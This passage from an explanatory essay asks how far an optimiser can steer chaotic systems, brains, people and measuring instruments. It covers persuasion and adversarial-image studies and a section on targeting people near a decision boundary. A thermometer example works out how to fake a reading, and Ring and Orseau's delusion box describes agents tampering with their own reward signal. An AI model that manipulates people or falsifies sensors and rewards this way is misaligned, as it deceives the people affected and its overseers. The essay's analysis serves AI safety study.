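Heninger used pinball to argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do, but good players do very well at the game. They keep the ball away from the disks by catching it on the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* took this as a refutation, arguing that unstable systems are hard to predict for the same reason that they are easy to control, and that control can make long forecasts unnecessary. The commenter also listed ways to get a high score without playing well or predicting a bounce, such as opening the back of the machine, putting false numbers over the display or paying a professional.

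In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to turn a chaotic motion into any of many regular ones by making small adjustments to something the controller can vary, such as a voltage. A chaotic system passes close to many repeating paths but never stays on them, because they are unstable. The controller chooses one of these paths, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes a small correction on each round. The method can work from recorded measurements, without equations known in advance. The wait may be long, and noise may knock the system off the path again.

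Suppose a departure from the path triples every round. The controller measures a departure of 0.001, which would grow to 0.003 by the next round, and applies a push that cancels 0.003. If the measurement was wrong by 0.0001, a departure of 0.0003 remains, and the controller corrects that on the next round. The pushes stay small as long as the measurements continue. Without further correction, an error of 0.0001 would grow to about 6 in ten rounds.

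Steering the system towards the path can also shorten the wait. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment in which small pushes quickly took a chaotic system from an arbitrary starting state to a chosen one. The chosen state had to be one the system could reach. In an example from *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), the system would typically have taken 10¹⁰ units of time to come near the target by itself, but took about 10 with control. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found that a simple version of the technique still worked despite noise, for systems described fairly well by a single changing number.

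NASA took advantage of a similar sensitivity in the 1980s. Its spacecraft ISEE-3 was circling a point of unstable balance between the Earth and the Sun when controllers decided to send it to the comet Giacobini–Zinner. They steered it with small thruster firings and a series of passes by the Moon, and it arrived in September 1985. The controllers knew the forces very accurately and had weeks or months between passes to measure the path and correct it, but someone trying to steer a fireman would have neither advantage.

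### How much information steering takes

The data-rate theorem, a result from control engineering, gives the amount of information a controller needs. In the model above, uncertainty grows by a factor of exp(a) in each unit of time. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can at best halve it. To keep the uncertainty from growing, the controller therefore needs at least a/ln 2 bits per unit of time. For the pencil, with a = 1, this is about 1.44 bits per unit, or 7.2 bits over five units.

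Knowing the start to within 0.0067 instead of 1 takes the same 7.2 bits, since 1/0.0067 is about 2 to the power 7.2. Feedback lets the information arrive gradually, without reducing the total. Some of that information may not have existed at the start, such as news of a draught that began later.

If a system is unstable in several independent directions, the controller needs enough bits for all of them. Controlling a single direction in which uncertainty doubles every 0.4 seconds takes 2.5 bits per second, which a conversation might supply. If a brain had a million independent directions in which uncertainty doubled every 10 milliseconds, full control would take 100 million bits per second, and nobody could deliver that by talking. Nobody knows how many such directions a brain has.

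The corrections also have to reach the right place. AI Impacts concludes that complete control of a brain is impossible, even with feedback. A controller would have to act faster than the Lyapunov time and supply inputs of the same kind as the disturbances it must cancel. If chaos amplifies the random motion of molecules inside the brain, some of those inputs would have to be microscopic and delivered inside the brain. But if activity at some intermediate scale isn't chaotic, it averages out the molecular noise, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the person's surroundings, which somebody else may be able to control.

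The long reply about pinball observed that fast control, accurate prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. Its example was the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which would escape within milliseconds if fast but fairly simple controllers didn't hold it in place. Sometimes a controller doesn't need to measure at all. An upside-down pendulum stays upright if its pivot vibrates fast enough. In the model, the vibration changes *a* from positive to negative, so errors shrink and the data-rate theorem no longer sets a minimum data rate. Rules and routines may have a similar effect on people. A manager who wants a clerk to approve a request has less to predict if the clerk works through a checklist.

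The claim also doesn't require complete control of a brain. The optimiser wants the fireman to leave early or the inspector to sign, and either can happen with countless patterns of neural activity. In an ordinary conversation, the speaker can watch the listener's face and change course every few seconds. That is too slow to follow anything that doubles in 10 milliseconds, but it may be fast enough to follow a mood. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from twenty people in which brain networks settled into stable states and moved between them in chaotic bursts. This fits Maxwell's view that singular points are isolated, and it suggests that a well-timed remark might have more effect during a burst, though the recordings don't test that.

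### A box of gas

An exchange among readers of Yudkowsky's essay led to a question about a system that is extremely sensitive but very hard to steer. In *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, Thomas Kwa imagines a one-metre cubical box containing one mole of argon (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) at room temperature. Somebody moves one atom by an angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre, in a random direction. After 20 seconds, one half of the box will contain slightly more atoms than the other. Kwa asks whether more than 51% of the possible moves would result in the same half having more atoms.

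Kwa thought not, because colliding atoms are a textbook case of chaos, each atom has millions of collisions in that time, and any sound waves have thousands of metres to die away. Another participant, habryka, expected that a forecaster who knew everything except the direction of that one move would be right more than 99.999% of the time, because with so many atoms some structure should remain predictable.

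Most respondents leaned towards Kwa. In the replies to *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, one participant used a growth rate from a study of simulated gases to estimate that the disturbance would grow by a factor of more than e⁸⁰⁰⁰ if nothing limited it, and would reach its maximum size within about a tenth of a second. Someone objected that sound can last for several seconds, which would be impossible if this were right. The first participant conceded that they had probably extrapolated too far from a result about a few hundred atoms.

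Others suggested that standing sound waves might preserve the information. A forecaster who knows every atom also knows the height and timing of each wave at the start, and moving one atom barely changes either. Whether the information survives then depends on how quickly the waves die away. Nobody in the discussion calculated this, and the question stayed open.

A rough estimate favours habryka's side of the 51% line. Assuming ordinary viscosity and heat conduction for argon, and perfectly smooth walls, the longest sound wave in the box would lose only about an eighth of its height in 20 seconds. That wave accounts for much of the difference between the two halves, so a perfectly informed forecaster might correctly pick the fuller half about four times in five, which is still far below 99.999%.

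Whichever answer is correct, nobody could use the single atom to choose which half ends up fuller. Moving it changes the path of almost every atom within a fraction of a second, but to know which move favours the left half, you would have to calculate every collision and know about every other disturbance. Even the change in gravity when somebody waves a hand ten kilometres away is enough to redirect an atom completely after about eight collisions.

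Tilting the box, however, is an easy way to choose which half is fuller. If the box stands on a level table in ordinary gravity, slowly raising its right side by a thousandth of a millimetre makes the left half fuller. The resulting difference is more than ten times the usual chance difference, so this works almost every time, and it doesn't require knowing where any atom is. So whether someone can steer a system depends on which pushes are available as well as on which result they want. In a brain, moving one ion may be like moving the atom, while making a telephone call to the person may be more like tilting the box.

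### Selecting and planning

The Outcome Pump can use the single atom without predicting which move favours the left half, because it resets time until the left half is fuller. Each run has an even chance of producing that result, so the pump needs two runs on average. Chaos makes forecasting hopeless but doesn't hinder the pump, so AI Impacts' argument gives no protection against it.

To aim precisely, the pump must still select a less probable outcome. Suppose random noise of strength 0.1 supplies the pushes in the earlier model, and the pump checks x after five units of time. One target is any value above 1, and another is any value between 0.9 and 1.1.

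| Growth rate a | Chance of a value above 1 | Chance of a value between 0.9 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.24% |
| 0 | 8% | 4% |
| −1 | 0.0004% | 0.003% |

Instability makes the loose target much easier to meet. The neutral system does best on the narrow target, because noise usually carries the unstable system far past 1, typically to a distance of about 33. A judge's single wrong verdict is more like the loose target, and a rescue that begins with a coincidence in a fireman's brain is more like the narrow one. So a sensitive brain helps the pump more in a judge than in a fireman, unless the fireman's training takes over once he has set out.

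A planner needs a forecast or feedback to aim a push, so it should prefer systems that respond strongly and predictably, as many sensors do. As AI Impacts notes, engineers design computers so that small disturbances don't flip their bits, and the same program started from the same state gives the same result. If the scanner in the burning building runs on ordinary software, a planner with a copy can test thousands of false signals in private, then use one that works. It can't rehearse on a copy of the inspector, and rehearsal wouldn't help it with a pump.

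A planner can also behave like a selector by trying things on real people. Suppose an excuse persuades 30% of inspectors, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A landlord who can ask for a different inspector after each refusal has an 88% chance of persuading one within six visits, without simulating anybody's brain. Unlike the pump, he can't erase his failures, and an inspector who has refused may warn the next one.

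## Estimate how easily people can be moved

The landlord who keeps asking for another inspector only needs to know that some inspectors give in. Researchers have measured how small an influence can change a nerve cell's activity, a judgement about a picture, a simple choice or a political opinion. The results vary widely, partly because a change inside the brain often doesn't change behaviour, or changes it in a way nobody intended.

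### Single neurons

Neurons signal by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in living rats' barrel cortex, the region that processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to and detectably raises the local network's firing rate (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*).

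Growth at that rate can't last long. Four such steps would turn one spike into more than 600,000, so inhibition or something else must cancel most of the growth. London and colleagues calculated that the amplification makes neurons' voltages wander by a few millivolts, and that this wandering is pure noise. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information in firing rates rather than in the exact timing of spikes. An extra spike is therefore rather like the displaced atom in the box of argon. It changes many details, but nobody has shown how to use it to produce a chosen result.

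A burst of spikes can have a larger effect. Other experimenters taught rats to respond whenever they felt a weak current in the barrel cortex, then made a single neuron fire about 14 spikes. On average, this induced a response in 5% of trials. Neurons that seemed inhibitory had stronger but more variable effects than excitatory ones. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, stimulating single cells in the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, had no such effect. *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018) found that an excitatory neuron's influence depends on how strongly it responds to whisker touch. An optimiser acting through a single neuron would therefore need information about which one to choose.

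In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) made neurons in the barrel cortex of mice sensitive to light, activated chosen groups with a laser, and gave the mice sugar water if they licked in response. Mice began to notice the activation at about 14 neurons, or roughly 140 spikes. Detection was halfway to its maximum at 22 neurons and close to the maximum at 37. As more of the chosen neurons fired, more of their neighbours fell silent, which kept the area's balance of activity at its usual level. But the mice's behaviour still depended on the chosen neurons, so this damping didn't hide the signal from the rest of the brain.

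These are very high gains, but they are weak evidence about steering. The mice licked because several days of training, starting with bright light over the whole region, had taught them to lick at any such signal. Like the bell in the fire station, the neurons triggered only a response that had already been learned. Training also raised the gain, since an animal that expects a faint signal in its cortex is easier to move than one that doesn't. From one session to the next, the rate of licking in response to small groups of neurons rose from 17% to 28%, and it rose about as much when the experimenters switched to different neurons.

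The mice licked on about 11% of trials in which nothing happened, so a pump whose target was a lick could reach it without the laser by resetting about nine times.

The doubling times in AI Impacts' argument from chaos may not hold for ordinary brain activity. One of them comes from epileptic seizures, when brain activity is simpler than usual. For normal activity, AI Impacts notes that researchers disagree about whether scalp recordings show chaos or just noise. Input from the senses can also suppress chaos. The neurons in a rabbit's olfactory bulb fire chaotically until the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, then settle into a regular rhythm. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, found something similar in a detailed simulation of rat cortex. The network's activity was chaotic, but weak input from the thalamus could briefly overcome the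 chaos and produce reliable spikes. Someone who wants to influence a brain in a particular way may therefore do better through the eyes and ears than by adding spikes directly.

### The energy of a decision

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has about 86 billion neurons. If each neuron fires once a second on average, a spike takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, even if we attribute all the brain's energy use to spikes. The 140 spikes that a mouse can notice would then take about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules. Lifting a 60-kilogram person by one metre takes about 590 joules, roughly 20 billion times as much, and the rescuer needs more energy to carry her down the stairs.

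Perceiving something also takes little extra energy. In *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008) calculated from recordings in primates that noticing a moving image, a change in a vibration or the separation of two streams of tones changes the cortex's local energy use by less than 6%. They suggest that total energy use hardly changes because some neurons fire more while others fire less. They also suggest that a brain scan based on blood flow could miss this change in activity.

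These numbers support the reader of Yudkowsky's essay who replied that neurons are tiny compared with a hole in a gas pipe, but they don't favour delicate interventions over ordinary ones. A voice emits roughly 10 microwatts of sound, so a three-second sentence delivers about 3 × 10⁻⁵ joules, about 20 million times less than the lift. A telephone call to the fireman therefore has an enormous gain in energy, and it needs no surgery, laser or training. An optimiser that considered only the energy delivered to the brain would prefer the spikes, but a planner also has to reach the neurons and find out which ones to activate.

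### Altered pictures

Slight, calculated changes to a picture's pixels can make a neural network mistake a bear for a truck, even though a person still plainly sees a bear. Researchers call these changes *adversarial perturbations*. Because each is designed to produce a particular answer, they offer a good test of whether people can be steered by faint changes to what they see.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed participants two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. They had altered one copy to make neural networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. Participants could look for as long as they liked before saying which copy looked more like a cat. When no colour value changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people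 gave the intended answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the changes gave it 85.3% of the time.

The effect is small, but it pushes people's choices in a particular direction. When the experimenters asked about trucks instead of cats, participants gave systematically different answers about the same pairs, so they weren't just picking the more distorted copy. The bias also grew with larger changes. But people who saw a single picture and had to name what it showed made few mistakes, even with changes of up to 16 levels. The perturbation could influence a choice when the rest of the picture gave no guidance, but it could rarely override a clear view of an object. Veerabadran and colleagues worried that somebody might use the technique to make a politician look more trustworthy, but they tested only categories of objects and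 animals.

Some earlier evidence that people and networks agree was less convincing. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and pictures. Participants seemed to guess from the short list of answers and from superficial features such as colour. When the experimenters controlled for these, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues dealt with part of this objection by asking opposite questions about the same pair of pictures.

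Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects. They used networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations to compute changes to pictures, showed each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked people to choose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes in the main experiment, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network didn't shift answers toward the target animal, and neither did blending in a picture of it.

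The change to the picture was larger too. Spread evenly, it would come to about 20 levels per colour value, ten times the limit in the 52% result. It's also unclear how much of the effect is a mistake by the viewer. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure visual noise, people named the target animal 70% of the time. The network had in effect drawn a faint animal in the noise, and the viewers who named it were reporting what they saw. Even so, a modest change to a picture, computed by a machine without any data from the viewers, led most of them to a chosen answer.

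Later work shows how far such a machine can stand in for a person. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extended the approach from people's answers to the activity of neurons in the visual system. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that a network can be robust without categorising pictures as people do. They generated 1,008 pictures that two robust networks confidently placed in different categories, then had sixty people choose between the two categories.

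Each of the four networks predicted people's answers about half the time, while the majority answer of the other participants predicted them about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because whenever one network in a pair matched a participant, the other didn't. But the design didn't guarantee that all four would come so close to that average, with none clearly better than the rest. A more informative comparison uses seventeen other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An optimiser that tests pushes on such a network will find some that work on people and some that work only on the network, and it would have to try them on people to tell which is which.

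### Simple choices

A sequence of small events can steer people more strongly than a single picture. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people play simple games. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate that network, and tested the adversary on real players.

In one game, players repeatedly chose between two coloured squares, and before each choice the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to give both squares the same total number of rewards, yet players chose the square it was steering them towards about 70% of the time. It achieved this partly by placing the other square's rewards at moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square and would probably miss them.

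In another game, players had to press a key for some shapes and hold back for others. The adversary raised the number of errors by almost a quarter by reordering the shapes. In a third game, players invested money with a trustee whom the adversary controlled. One version of the adversary learned to earn as much as possible for the trustee, and another learned to make both sides' earnings equal. So the same method could steer players towards quite different results.

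This is better evidence of steering than the neuron experiments, because the players had no trained response to the push and the adversary could choose where to steer them. The adversary also got feedback after every choice and could adjust. But the games were repetitive and little was at stake. The adversary controlled almost everything a player could learn about the two squares, whereas a fireman has other sources of information about a fire.

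### Conversations and campaigns

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The models argued for an assigned position, and people rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale. A conversation moved opinion by about 9 points on average, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved it by about 16. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use, by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

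Rating an opinion on a scale is different from acting on it, but later work measured actions too. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and another group of colleagues, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Election campaigns have had much less success. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on visits, calls, letters and advertising in the United States, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

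Both results can be correct. The people in the chatbot experiments had agreed to hold a conversation, often about an issue they had seldom considered, and nobody argued the other side. In a general election, voters already know the parties, hear from both campaigns and can ignore the canvasser. The two kinds of experiment also measured different outputs, and a clear change in opinion can leave nearly all decisions unchanged. Suppose 45% of voters are firmly on one side, 45% firmly on the other, and the remaining 10% spread evenly across the middle 60 points of a 100-point scale. If a message moves everybody 9 points in one direction, only 1.5% of voters cross the midpoint and change their vote. Campaign messages may not move opinions this far.

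Kalla and Broockman did find effects in two rare circumstances. In the first, campaigns contacted voters long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but it faded. In the second, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested unusually heavily in identifying persuadable voters.

### What keeps people steady

The first reader who doubted that brains are easy to influence pointed to their redundancy, for which there is good evidence. *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* notes that a neuron's response to the same touch varies a lot from trial to trial, and that small groups of neurons are about seven times better than single ones at identifying which whisker was touched. Destroying tens of neurons in the region that processes whisker touch didn't affect mice's behaviour in a detection task. According to *Columnar Lesions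 in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance*, this isn't surprising, since even much larger damage there doesn't impair detection, although it does impair the ability to judge where an object is.

Yet mice readily notice when someone activates tens of neurons in the same region. Redundancy protects against a missing signal much better than against a false one. A building with a hundred smoke alarms is safe if one fails, but any one of them can empty the building with a false alarm. A network can also be both stable and sensitive. In the simulations of *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks*, this was possible when the neurons that received many connections tended to send out few.

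Computer engineers protect chips from radiation by running three copies of a circuit and taking the majority result. If radiation upsets each copy independently with a probability of one in a thousand, it upsets two or more of them only about three times in a million. This design doesn't protect against somebody who can upset two copies at once. Much the same is true of a brain. A false report of a fire reaches all the neurons that the fireman's brain uses to understand a telephone call, however many there are.

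Settled beliefs are a better defence, because neither messages nor noise can easily change them. People often interpret new evidence to fit what they already think, and the average effect of zero in the campaign experiments suggests that firm political loyalties are hard to shift. An optimiser that needs one particular person to act against a settled view may have no easy way to make that happen. But settled training and routine can make people easier to move, as when the right call sends out a fireman.

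Influences can also cancel out. If many people each receive a small random push, about as many move one way as the other. One of the main questions in the 2024 dispute about the 2028 election was whether this cancellation protects a large group from small disturbances.

### The election dispute

Thomas Kwa and habryka disagreed about whether quantum randomness could decide the 2028 US presidential election, as they did about the box of gas. They asked whether somebody who knew everything else about the world in January 2024 could name the winner with more than 99.9% confidence. Kwa thought not, because radioactive decays move particles slightly, weather and other chaotic systems magnify the differences, and a storm, a pandemic, an assassination or a candidate's cancer may decide an election. habryka thought a system as large as the world must have many large-scale patterns that survive such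 disturbances, and that an all-knowing forecaster would know all of them, while people know only the obvious ones, such as economic trends.

Kwa supposed that the best human forecasts of the margin have a standard deviation of 76 electoral votes around a tie, and that 10% of the variance is truly random. If the random part and the rest both follow a bell curve, random events change the winner in about one such election in ten. Even if only one part in 100,000 of the variance were random, they would change the winner in about one in a thousand. So habryka's argument requires hidden patterns to account for almost all of the variance.

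That calculation averages over close elections and landslides. Somebody objected that the question is specifically about the 2028 election, which probably won't be close. Steven Byrnes allowed for this by multiplying his 10% chance of a close election by at least a 1% chance that rerunning the random events would then change the result, which gives at least 0.1%. His own guess was between 1% and 10%.

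Another participant argued from the law of large numbers that even if randomness changed one vote in a thousand, the changes would go in both directions and nearly cancel. The 2000 election is a good test because George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. Suppose that 6,000 of Florida's voters, one in a thousand, were so undecided that chance settled each vote separately. Their combined effect on the margin would typically be about 77 votes, so independent noise would almost never have changed the result.

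Weather, however, affects many voters at once, so its effects don't cancel out across a crowd. One participant estimated that two inches of rain on one strongly Republican county in the Florida panhandle would have reduced Bush's lead by about 630 votes. Of about 140 early-November days sampled from that area, one was wet enough. Decisions by a few individuals, such as whether to run for office or release damaging information, don't cancel out either.

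Correlated events such as storms are probably enough to make Kwa right, but an election that depends on chance can't necessarily be steered. A planner can't make two inches of rain fall, although a pump could get a day with that much rain after about 140 resets.

### People near a decision boundary

Random pushes on the 6,000 undecided voters moved the margin by about 77 votes, because most of the pushes cancelled out. An optimiser that can choose its pushes could move the margin by 6,000 if they all go in one direction and succeed. To overturn a margin of 537 votes, it has to win only 269 more of these voters than an even split would give it. It doesn't need to change any votes among the other 99.9% of the electorate.

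A small average effect doesn't rule out an optimiser reaching its target by influencing people, as a simple model shows. Suppose each person has a leaning and says yes if it is above zero and no if it is below. Leanings follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a push raises a leaning by 0.1. If the optimiser pushes everybody, about 4% of them change from no to yes. An experimenter would report a small effect, even though the push changes the answer of everyone just below zero. If the optimiser could identify those people and push only them, it would succeed every time and change as many answers with one twenty-fifth of the pushes.

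Identifying people who are easily moved is the hard part. If the optimiser can estimate each person's leaning only to within a typical error of 0.5, even its best candidates change their answer just 9% of the time. With an error of 0.1, they change it 38% of the time. The optimiser has to know a person's leaning to within about the size of its push. Otherwise it must push harder, or push many people, most of whom won't change their answer.

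*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes an attempt to find such boundaries in vision by generating pictures that lie between two categories, such as a frog and a turtle. The experimenters used people's answers to adjust a network to the group, which improved its predictions by about 4 percentage points, and then to each individual, which added about 2 more. They then used the individual models to choose pictures intended to push particular people towards particular answers. People also took longer over the pictures that divided opinion, so an observer may be able to tell from someone's hesitation that they are near a boundary.

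The campaign experiments fit this picture, since one of the rare exceptions involved heavy spending on finding persuadable voters. So does the weak effect of tailoring arguments in the chatbot experiments. Changing what a model says to each person is different from choosing which people it talks to, and the experiments tested only the former. (Language models trained on users' approval may come to treat some users differently from others, which *Check what trained AI systems have done* discusses.)

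An optimiser can also choose when to act. A person who is firmly decided today may waver next week. In the game with two squares, the adversary gained much of its advantage from timing. One participant in the election dispute used to make everyday decisions with an app that supplied quantum random numbers. Whoever controlled the app could have steered those decisions completely, without any persuasion.

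But some targets leave the optimiser little choice about whom to influence or when. If only one fire crew is near enough to reach the mother, the optimiser must work with that crew in the next few minutes. If one inspector covers the whole town and can't be hurried or flattered, the landlord may find it easier to run the boiler than to sway the inspector. People are easiest to exploit when any of many people will do, when the optimiser can wait, and when a single yes is enough.

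| Level | Push | Effect | Gain | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron in a rat | One extra spike | About 28 more spikes in connected neurons | High on nearby neurons | None shown |
| Group of neurons in a trained mouse | About 140 spikes | The mouse begins to notice | Very high on the trained response | Only towards the trained response |
| Faintly altered picture | Up to 2 levels in 255 | 52% intended answers, against 50% by chance | Low | Weak, but in a chosen direction |
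| More strongly altered picture | About 20 levels in 255 | 60% name the chosen animal, against 11% by chance | High | Good among nine categories |
| Repeated simple choices | Timing of rewards | About 70% choose the intended square | Moderate | Good within the game |
| Conversation with a chatbot | One conversation | About 9 points on a 100-point scale | Moderate on opinions | Good on the issues tested |
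| Campaign contact in a general election | A visit, call, letter or advertisement | About zero on average | Very low on votes | Poor, except sometimes among persuadable voters |
| Person near a decision boundary | A slight argument or a well-timed request | Can reverse the decision | High on that decision | Good if the optimiser can find the person in time |

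## Estimate how easily a measurement can be moved

An optimiser that can't find a person near a decision boundary may still find an instrument whose reading is easy to change. Suppose the landlord's cold flat now has an electronic thermometer that sends its readings to the council, where an inspector passes any flat at 20 °C or above. The measurement runs from the air in the room to a small sensing bead, then to a number in memory, then to the inspector, who enters a pass or a fail. A change at any of these steps can turn a fail into a pass. The table assumes the flat is at 10 °C.

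| Link | A change that produces a pass | Approximate energy | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event (the air in the flat) | Warming the air by 10 °C | 600,000 joules | Fuel |
| Detector (a bead weighing 0.01 grams) | Warming the bead by 10 °C | 0.1 joules | Access to the thermometer |
| Digital record (the stored reading) | Changing one bit | 10⁻¹⁴ joules | Access to the memory, and the right bit |
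| Judge (the inspector) | A spoken excuse | 3 × 10⁻⁵ joules of sound | An inspector who will accept it |
| Score (the pass or fail on file) | Changing one bit | 10⁻¹⁴ joules | Access to the council's records |

The smallest change that works depends on how far the reading is from the pass mark. Warming the bead to 20 °C takes only a hundredth as much heat from 19.9 °C as from 10 °C. This relationship is less regular in the digital record. Suppose the thermometer stores tenths of a degree in eight bits, so 10.0 °C is stored as 100, or 01100100 in binary. Changing the first bit adds 128 and turns the reading into 22.8 °C, but changing any other single bit leaves it below 20 °C. A random error in one bit therefore produces a pass one time in eight. At 19.9 °C, three of the eight possible errors would produce a pass.

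### Why sensors have high gain

A thermometer should take as little heat as possible from the room, or it will change the temperature it is supposed to measure. A small bead takes less heat than a large one and follows changes faster. But it is also easier to heat with a cigarette lighter, which can raise the reading while barely warming the room.

Many detectors then amplify the signal. In a photomultiplier, a tube that detects faint light, a single photon can knock one electron loose. A voltage drives the electron into a metal plate, where it knocks out several more. If each electron releases four others at each of ten plates, the tube produces about a million electrons, enough for ordinary electronics to register.

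Finally, a threshold turns this pulse into a record of either one count or none. As with the mousetrap, a tiny addition changes the result only if the pulse is already just below the threshold. The later links then copy the record accurately, even if it is wrong.

The fifth premise, that brains and sensors have high gain, is easier to defend for sensors than for brains, because engineers design sensors to have it. But they design each sensor for a particular input. The thermometer responds strongly to heat at the bead, whatever the source, and hardly at all to a shout.

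### The Schaerbeek count

In Belgium's federal election of 18 May 2003, voters in Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, recorded their choices on magnetic cards and put the cards in a ballot box connected to a PC. That night, the totals gave one candidate more preference votes than the candidate's whole party list had received. Investigators traced the problem to one polling station, recounted its cards, and found a difference of exactly 4,096 votes. The recount corrected the total, so the error didn't affect the result. The Collège d'experts, the panel that checked the voting systems for Belgium's parliaments, describes the investigation in its *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003).

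The number 4,096 is 2¹², the value of the 13th bit in a binary counter. The program set its counters to zero when the station opened and added up the votes when the station closed. If the 13th bit changed from 0 to 1 in between, the change would have added 4,096 votes. The panel found no instruction in the program that could explain the error and no fault in the PC, and its tests didn't reproduce the error. It concluded that a spontaneous change in one bit was "very probably" the cause.

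That conclusion rests on the size of the error and on ruling out other causes. Changing a single bit shifts a count by a power of two. The error of 4,096 is good evidence of such a change, because only 14 of the whole numbers up to 10,000 are powers of two. But some software faults also produce powers of two, and a clean test can't exclude a hardware fault that appeared only once. So the recount establishes the size of the error, while the single changed bit is a strong inference about its cause.

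The evidence is weaker for the popular explanation that a particle from space changed the bit. The panel named no physical cause. Next Nature's *Sun influences elections* (2017) reports that, 14 years after the vote, the academic Bharat Bhuva told a scientific meeting that solar radiation was the most likely cause.

The error was noticed because it produced an impossible total. Paul (2003), a critic who reviewed the program's published source code, found that the program allowed for at most 2,000 votes per station, so no true count could reach 4,096. An error in the fifth bit would have changed the count by only 16 votes and might have escaped notice. The panel thought Schaerbeek was very probably an isolated case, but a search for impossible totals will tend to miss small errors.

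The counter had a very high gain, since changing one bit changed the count by 4,096 votes. But nobody chose which candidate would benefit, so the incident is evidence of sensitivity, not of steering.

### Sensitive or unguarded

In 2003, the ballot-box program kept only one count. According to the Collège d'experts' report on the June 2004 elections, by then it kept two copies of every counter and compared them at closing. If they differed, the program warned the operator and produced no disk of results. Paul, who mainly objected that the program failed to keep votes anonymous, agreed that the new procedure could detect some memory errors. Each counter could be changed as easily as before, but the program would now detect a change in only one copy.

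A measurement may be easy to move because the device responds to a tiny push, or because nobody checks what is happening to it. A paper ledger isn't sensitive, since somebody has to pick up a pen to change it, but it is still easy to alter if it lies in an unlocked office.

Which of these matters more depends on the optimiser. The Outcome Pump favours a false reading when sensor errors are more common than the true event, and a lock on the ballot box doesn't make spontaneous errors rarer. A second counter helps, because both would have to fail in the same way. A planner needs hardly any energy to change a bit once it has access, so for a planner the lock may matter more than the electronics. The Schaerbeek incident is therefore more informative about pumps than about planners.

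### The delusion box

An agent that can easily tamper with its own sensor may or may not have a reason to do so. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with a thought experiment in which tampering takes no effort. Everything the agent observes first passes through a *delusion box*, which leaves it unaltered until the agent reprograms the box. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program that can replace the observations with anything the agent likes.

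Their agents are idealised. Ring and Orseau based them on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every environment a computer program could produce. The agents have already explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists, and the world outside can't read or alter the program they send it. (*Delusion Box*, a reference entry on the idea, notes that Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward.)

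One of the agents maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations. Let p be its confidence that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Its expected average reward from using the box is at least p, because the box can supply a reward of 1 every time. Its expected average reward from leaving the box alone is at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes it always receives the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not earlier. This upper limit is about 67% when r is 0.5 and about 91% when r is 0.9.

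An agent that gains by reaching a goal quickly feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that gains by predicting its observations feeds itself predictable ones. But an agent that seeks knowledge doesn't consistently feed itself observations, because it learns little from those it wrote itself.

The reward-maximiser needs to fake only the reward, so it can keep observing the world. Ring and Orseau also considered a special case in which the environment could alter the agent's code. The reward-maximiser's best policy was then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. An agent that has taken over its own reward may therefore still have reasons to act on the world.

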